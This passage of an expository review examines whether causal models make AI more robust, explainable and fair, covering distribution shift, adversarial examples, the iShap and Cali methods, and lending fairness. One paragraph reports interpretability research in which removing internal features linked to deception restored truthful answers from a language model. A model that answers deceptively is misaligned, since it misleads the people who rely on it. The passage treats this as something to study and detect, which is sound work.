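The point about hidden confounders is stronger, but it makes the advice to use causal features harder to follow. If researchers who consult the medical and social science literature cannot pick features with stable relationships, a hospital will struggle too. Machlanski and colleagues accept that causality cannot be reduced to a rule for choosing features, and that non-causal features may stay useful when shifts are small.

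More recent work has not established that causal methods make predictions hold up better when data change. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, notes that on standard benchmarks, existing methods for handling new environments do not consistently beat ordinary training, partly because their assumptions do not match the changes that occur. The benchmarks may also not test correlational models hard enough. Machlanski and colleagues cite work by Salaudeen and others on when a benchmark tests causal methods fairly. That work considers cases where spurious correlations reverse. In the hospital example, such a reversal raises the error of the predictor that uses the lab test to 5.96.

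### What a robust agent must have learned

The strongest support for the claim that robust AI needs causal models is a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It concerns an agent, which may be a simple classifier, that observes some variables and makes a decision. The theorem assumes the following:

- A causal graph describes the environment, including all common causes, though the agent need not observe every variable.
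- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a model predicts the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, for example by setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it.

The agent may know which change has occurred, but it cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely tuned cases, an observer could then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that affects how good the outcome is. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best possible ones, the more accurate the reconstruction, and for a perfect agent it is exact. In the proof, they vary the mixture of interventions, find the points at which the agent's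 decision switches, and use those points to work out the graph and its probabilities.

The hospital example illustrates the theorem, although the theorem covers only variables with finitely many values. An agent that learns that the noise in the lab test has risen to variance 4 should switch from 0.2X + 0.8Z to 0.8X + 0.2Z, which has an error of 0.8. To find the right weights for every such change, it needs to know how exposure, illness and test are related. Always using X alone does not meet the theorem's standard, because the error is 0.8 above the minimum in normal conditions. The theorem therefore supports having a causal model, but not predicting only from causes, the rule that Nastl and Hardt tested.

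The theorem applies to any agent that is robust enough, whatever its architecture and training, so it does not imply that engineers must build in a causal model by hand. The agent has learned the model in the sense that its decisions contain the information, which does not mean that anyone could find a graph by inspecting the network. A large neural network trained in many environments might be robust enough. But if the training data do not determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from them without further assumptions, and so no agent can be robust in this sense.

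The standard is also much higher than most applications require. A model for ten hospitals has to cope only with the differences between those hospitals, not with every possible intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have learned only part of the causal model, and note that some shifts, such as new selection bias, are not naturally described as interventions. Their result comes close to proving Pearl's claim that robustness "in its broadest form" requires a causal model, but it does not establish how much of a causal model a useful system needs.

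### Adversarial attacks

Robustness can also mean resistance to attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, such as an image with changes too small for people to notice. A distribution shift comes from a change in the world or in how data are collected, whereas an attacker looks for the weak points of one particular model.

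Predicting only from causes does not protect against falsified records. Suppose an attacker can change one entry in the hospital's records by 1 unit. Falsifying the lab test Z moves the prediction 0.2X + 0.8Z by 0.8 and leaves the causal prediction unchanged. Falsifying the exposure X moves the first prediction by only 0.2 but the causal prediction by 1. The patient's real exposure has not changed, so neither has the illness, and the causal prediction is wrong even though the mechanism between them is stable.

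Vreeken's group studies this kind of robustness without causal models. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025), which Vreeken co-wrote and which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, examines whether "flat" networks resist attacks better. A network is flat if small changes to its weights barely affect its loss, the measure of error used in training. The paper proves that flatness limits how much the loss can rise close to a given input, but that this protection does not extend across all inputs.

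They tested this on standard image classifiers by rescaling the weights of one layer, which made the networks flatter or sharper without retraining. In flatter networks, the loss stayed almost constant as an attack began and then rose abruptly, but the region where it stayed almost constant was too small to stop the attack from changing the label. Under a stronger attack, sharpness peaked near the point where the label changed and then fell almost to zero, leaving the altered image in a flat region where the network assigned the wrong label with high confidence.

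The formula for sharpness explains why. One of its factors is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives each class. With two classes, this factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, whether or not it is right.

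## Whether causal models give better explanations and fairer decisions

People who ask why a bank's model turned down their loan application may want to know which parts of the application led it to predict a default, or they may want to know what would make them more likely to repay. Only the second question, which is about the world rather than the model, requires knowing what causes people to default.

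The answers can differ because good predictors often rely on effects of the outcome. In the hospital example, the best predictor gives the lab test a weight of 0.8, though changing the test result would not change the illness. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a model that uses symptoms to predict which hospital visitors have Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor, but it does not change whether the visitor is infected.

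A real cause can also look unimportant. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measure the effect of a feature as E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)], the difference in the average outcome between setting the feature one standard deviation above its mean and one below. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, a predictor that has X₂ gains little from X₁, so standard methods rate X₁ as unimportant even if changing it would change Y a lot. For example, hot weather leads to more drownings by bringing more people to the beach, but a model that has the number of bathers does not need the temperature to predict drownings.

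A correlational explanation can therefore be true, such as a report that the hospital's model relies mainly on the lab test. But such reports do not show how to change the outcome, and people often read them as if they did. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied research slips from claims about a model's predictions to claims about the outcome itself, usually without saying so.

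Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026), in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, take the stricter view that a meaningful explanation should reflect how the data are generated. That is too strict for someone who wants to challenge a decision. If a bank's model marks applicants down for something that has no bearing on repayment, an explanation of what causes default would leave out the fact they need. König and colleagues likewise distinguish explanations for contesting a decision, which should be true to the model, from advice on what to do next, which should be true to the world.

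Bad advice can hurt the bank as well as the applicant. Avasarala (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, gives the example of applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores, which does not make them more likely to repay. A bank that promises to approve everyone who follows such advice commits itself to bad loans, but without that promise, the model may have changed by the time applicants reapply. In Avasarala's experiments on credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave applicants less incentive to game the system.

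A model that predicts only from causes would bring the two kinds of explanation closer together, which is probably the best argument for the "inherently interpretable" causal models that Vreeken's group wants. The two would still differ because changing one cause in the real world may also change other features, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out. So even with such a model, the advice depends on how the features affect each other.

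### Explaining a model's predictions

iShap, the group's main method for explaining individual predictions, builds on Shap and does not use a causal graph. Shap is a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the average prediction, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

Shap can mislead when features interact. Suppose a model adds 8 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk of default if the loan is large and the applicant has just changed jobs, and adds nothing otherwise. If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, the average addition is 2 points. An applicant who meets both is 6 points above average, and Shap assigns 3 points to each feature. But either asking for a small loan or staying in the old job would alone have lowered the predicted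 risk by all 8 points.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, designed iShap to report such features together. It works as follows:

1. Test each pair of features for interaction, meaning that their joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects.
2. Link the pairs that interact, and consider only groups whose members are connected by these links.
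3. Choose the grouping that minimises (f(x) − Σ v(Sᵢ))² + λ × (number of pairs within groups). Here f(x) is the prediction relative to the average, v(Sᵢ) is the effect of fixing the features in group Sᵢ at their actual values, and λ sets the penalty for large groups.
4. Divide the prediction among the groups as Shap would among single features.

In the loan example, fixing either feature alone raises the average prediction by 2 points. Treating them separately therefore accounts for 4 of the 6 points and leaves a squared error of 4. Grouping them leaves no error but adds a penalty of λ, so iShap groups them if λ is below 4.

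The researchers tested how well the explanations predicted a model's output on new cases, made by mixing the features of two existing ones. On a credit dataset, iShap explained about 90% of the variation in the output, compared with 60–70% for Shap and two other methods. The version published at the KDD conference in 2025 adds a user study, which suggests people find iShap more interpretable and trustworthy. The accuracy test is better evidence than the user study because people can trust a wrong explanation.

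A case from the preprint shows how readers could easily draw the wrong causal conclusion. A model trained on 1,540 hospitalised Covid patients correctly predicted that a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes would survive. According to Shap, hypertension raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.1 percentage points, which makes it look protective. iShap grouped hypertension with age and diabetes and showed a strong positive interaction. Both illnesses generally lower the predicted chance of survival, but less for this patient than for the mostly older patients in the data. iShap's explanation still describes only the model, and Xu and colleagues warn that their explanations "do not make causal statements about the underlying data generating process".

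### Explaining what happens inside language models

The group also looks for combinations of features inside language models. In Teodora Kamova's bachelor thesis, removing the combinations linked to deception restored the truthful answer in some cases where the model had answered deceptively. According to CISPA, the features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

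Kamova, Nils Walter and Joscha Cueppers also had a paper on "causal conjunctions" in language models accepted for a spotlight presentation at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop. Similarly, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, reports that groups of features captured concepts and relations more fully than single features did.

"Causal" here refers to what happens inside the model. Researchers can change a model's features directly and run it again, so they can test causal claims by experiment, without a causal graph of the world. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation between features and deception. However, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that removing a component shows only how the removal affects behaviour on the tested prompts. In their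 view, it does not show that the component is the only mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the effect will carry over to new prompts. Kamova's result therefore shows that the removed features affect deceptive answers, but those features may not produce the deception. Removing features that represent the topic of a question, for instance, could also stop a model from lying about it.

### Explaining unusual events in the world

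Cali, a method for explaining anomalies, needs a causal graph. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, designed it to find the variable where an anomaly started and whether that variable was measured wrongly or its mechanism really changed. When a factory gets a strange pressure reading, a measurement error may call for a new sensor, while a real change may call for an emergency shutdown.

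The ice cream example shows how Cali distinguishes recording errors from real changes. In a normal 30-degree month, the coast has 1.5 million bathers and, ignoring noise, 1.5 drownings. Suppose the records for such a month show only 300,000 bathers but normal ice cream sales. If there were still 1.5 drownings, the simplest explanation is a recording error in the number of bathers. Otherwise two mechanisms must have changed at once: fewer people bathed, and bathing became five times as dangerous. If drownings also fell to 0.3, the simplest explanation is that fewer people really bathed, perhaps because the beach was closed. Otherwise the numbers of bathers and drownings must both have been recorded wrongly.

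Cali fits each variable as a smooth function of its direct causes plus noise, with a method that limits the influence of anomalies. It first treats every record as normal, then searches for values that are unlikely given their causes. It attributes such a value to a recording error or a changed mechanism only if doing so improves the fit by more than the penalty for each added anomaly.

This can't work for a variable with no effects in the graph. If only the number of drownings is unusual, there are no variables further down the graph to check whether the number is real, and more data of the same kind will not help.

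Suhr and colleagues tested Cali on simulated data with 15 variables, where it located root causes better than competing methods with either the true causal graph or a learned one. On measurements from a physical testbed with a known causal graph, it ranked 90% of the true root causes at the top for medium-strength anomalies when it had that graph. With a learned graph it did worse, and for strong anomalies it did less well than a method that combines Shapley values with a neural network and uses no causal graph. The researchers note that the testbed's graph is shallow, which helps methods that ignore causal structure, and that the learned graphs differed substantially from the true one. No method did well on immune-cell data, where the anomalies were weaker. The results support using a causal graph when it is already known, but offer less support when it has to be learned from data.

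The most concrete examples come from 5,000 New York taxi trips. One trip was recorded as 9.4 miles long, though it took 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. Cali attributed this to an error in the recorded distance. It attributed two $52 fares for very short trips to a change in how the fare was set, and the records confirmed that a flat fare for JFK airport applied. The researchers chose these examples from the cases where Cali was most confident, so the examples do not show how often it is right.

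Flaxman and colleagues try to avoid needing a causal graph. They trained a neural network on simulated tables with known causal effects so that it could estimate the effect of every feature in a new table. In simulations with linear effects, the correlation between its estimates and the true effects was 0.95, but it fell to 0.74 with hidden confounders. The method still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into the training simulations. When the data fit several causal structures equally well, the network can at best average over them.

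### Fairness in a lending example

Vreeken himself has done very little on fairness. Apart from the ELLIS listing and the course topic described earlier, the closest work from his group is a 2024 bachelor thesis by Anton Voran. According to CISPA, Voran developed a way to find where a neural network encodes a bias and to adjust it by intervening on the neurons involved. This section therefore relies on other researchers for the argument that causal models make decisions fairer, and Vreeken may not agree with all of it.

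That case starts from the fact that the same statistics can come from fair or unfair treatment. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applications for small loans and 40% of applications for large ones, whichever group the applicant belongs to. In group A, 75% of applicants ask for small loans, against 25% in group B. The bank therefore approves 70% of applicants from A and 50% from B. Two causal graphs could explain the gap:

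- Group → loan size → approval. Applicants decide for themselves how much to borrow, and those in B tend to want more.
- Group → bank's advice → loan size → approval. The bank's advisers steer applicants from B towards large loans.

Many people would accept the gap in approval rates if the graph had no advisers, but almost everyone would call the steering discriminatory. No fairness measure based only on group, loan size and approval can distinguish the two cases. Overall approval rates differ by 20 points in both, and approval rates for loans of the same size do not differ in either. The remedies also differ, because the bank can end the steering without changing its approval rule.

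*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar graph for university admissions. Race affects admission through several paths, including choice of department and home address, and the graph separates fair paths from unfair ones.

Researchers have turned this idea into formal criteria. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The bank fails this test under both graphs, because group affects approval in both. Path-specific criteria prohibit only effects along paths judged unfair, so they can allow group to affect approval through freely chosen loan sizes but not through steering.

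These criteria are reliable only if the graph is correct. The bank's records do not include the advice, so the bank and its critics could each defend a different graph with the same data. Causal discovery from those records could not help settle the dispute, for the reasons given earlier, but an experiment could. For example, researchers could send advisers applicants from both groups with identical finances and compare the recommendations.

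Even people who agree on the graph may disagree about fairness. Applicants from B may need larger loans because past discrimination left their families with smaller savings. A causal graph can't show whether the bank should make up for that, because this is a moral question.

### Balancing fairness with other goals

Binkyte and colleagues argue more broadly that a causal approach is "essential" for balancing fairness with accuracy, privacy, robustness and explainability. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict reoffending, which was more likely to classify Black defendants as high-risk. They suggest that a causal model might trace this disparity to heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, and that adjusting for the heavier policing could make predictions fairer and more accurate.

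This is plausible where the data are biased. If police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods for the same amount of crime, arrest records exaggerate the differences in offending, and correcting them should improve predictions of actual offending. The same correction could make the tool look less accurate if its users judge it by later arrests. In other cases the conflict is real. If large loans in the lending example do default more often, a bank that ignores loan size to close the gap will make worse predictions, whatever causal graph it uses.

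Binkyte and colleagues are more tentative about privacy. Developers often protect personal data by adding noise during training, which can reduce accuracy most for minority groups. A causal graph could show which relationships the noise should leave intact, but they acknowledge that research connecting causality and privacy is still very limited. On robustness, they expect models based on stable causal relationships to be more accurate in new settings. Nastl and Hardt's results on 16 prediction tasks count against this, since the models that used all the features did best in new environments too.

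They also write that explainability comes "pre-packaged with the causal framework". That holds for explanations of the world if the causal graph is right. But a correct graph of why borrowers default would not show how a neural network calculated one applicant's score.

Binkyte and her co-authors base their position on a review of earlier work, not on a system that achieves all these goals together. They accept that graphs drawn by experts can be subjective, that stronger privacy often makes models less useful, and that some conflicts over fairness are about values. Causality is useful in those conflicts but far from "essential", since by their own account it can make each side's assumptions explicit but offers no definitive solution.
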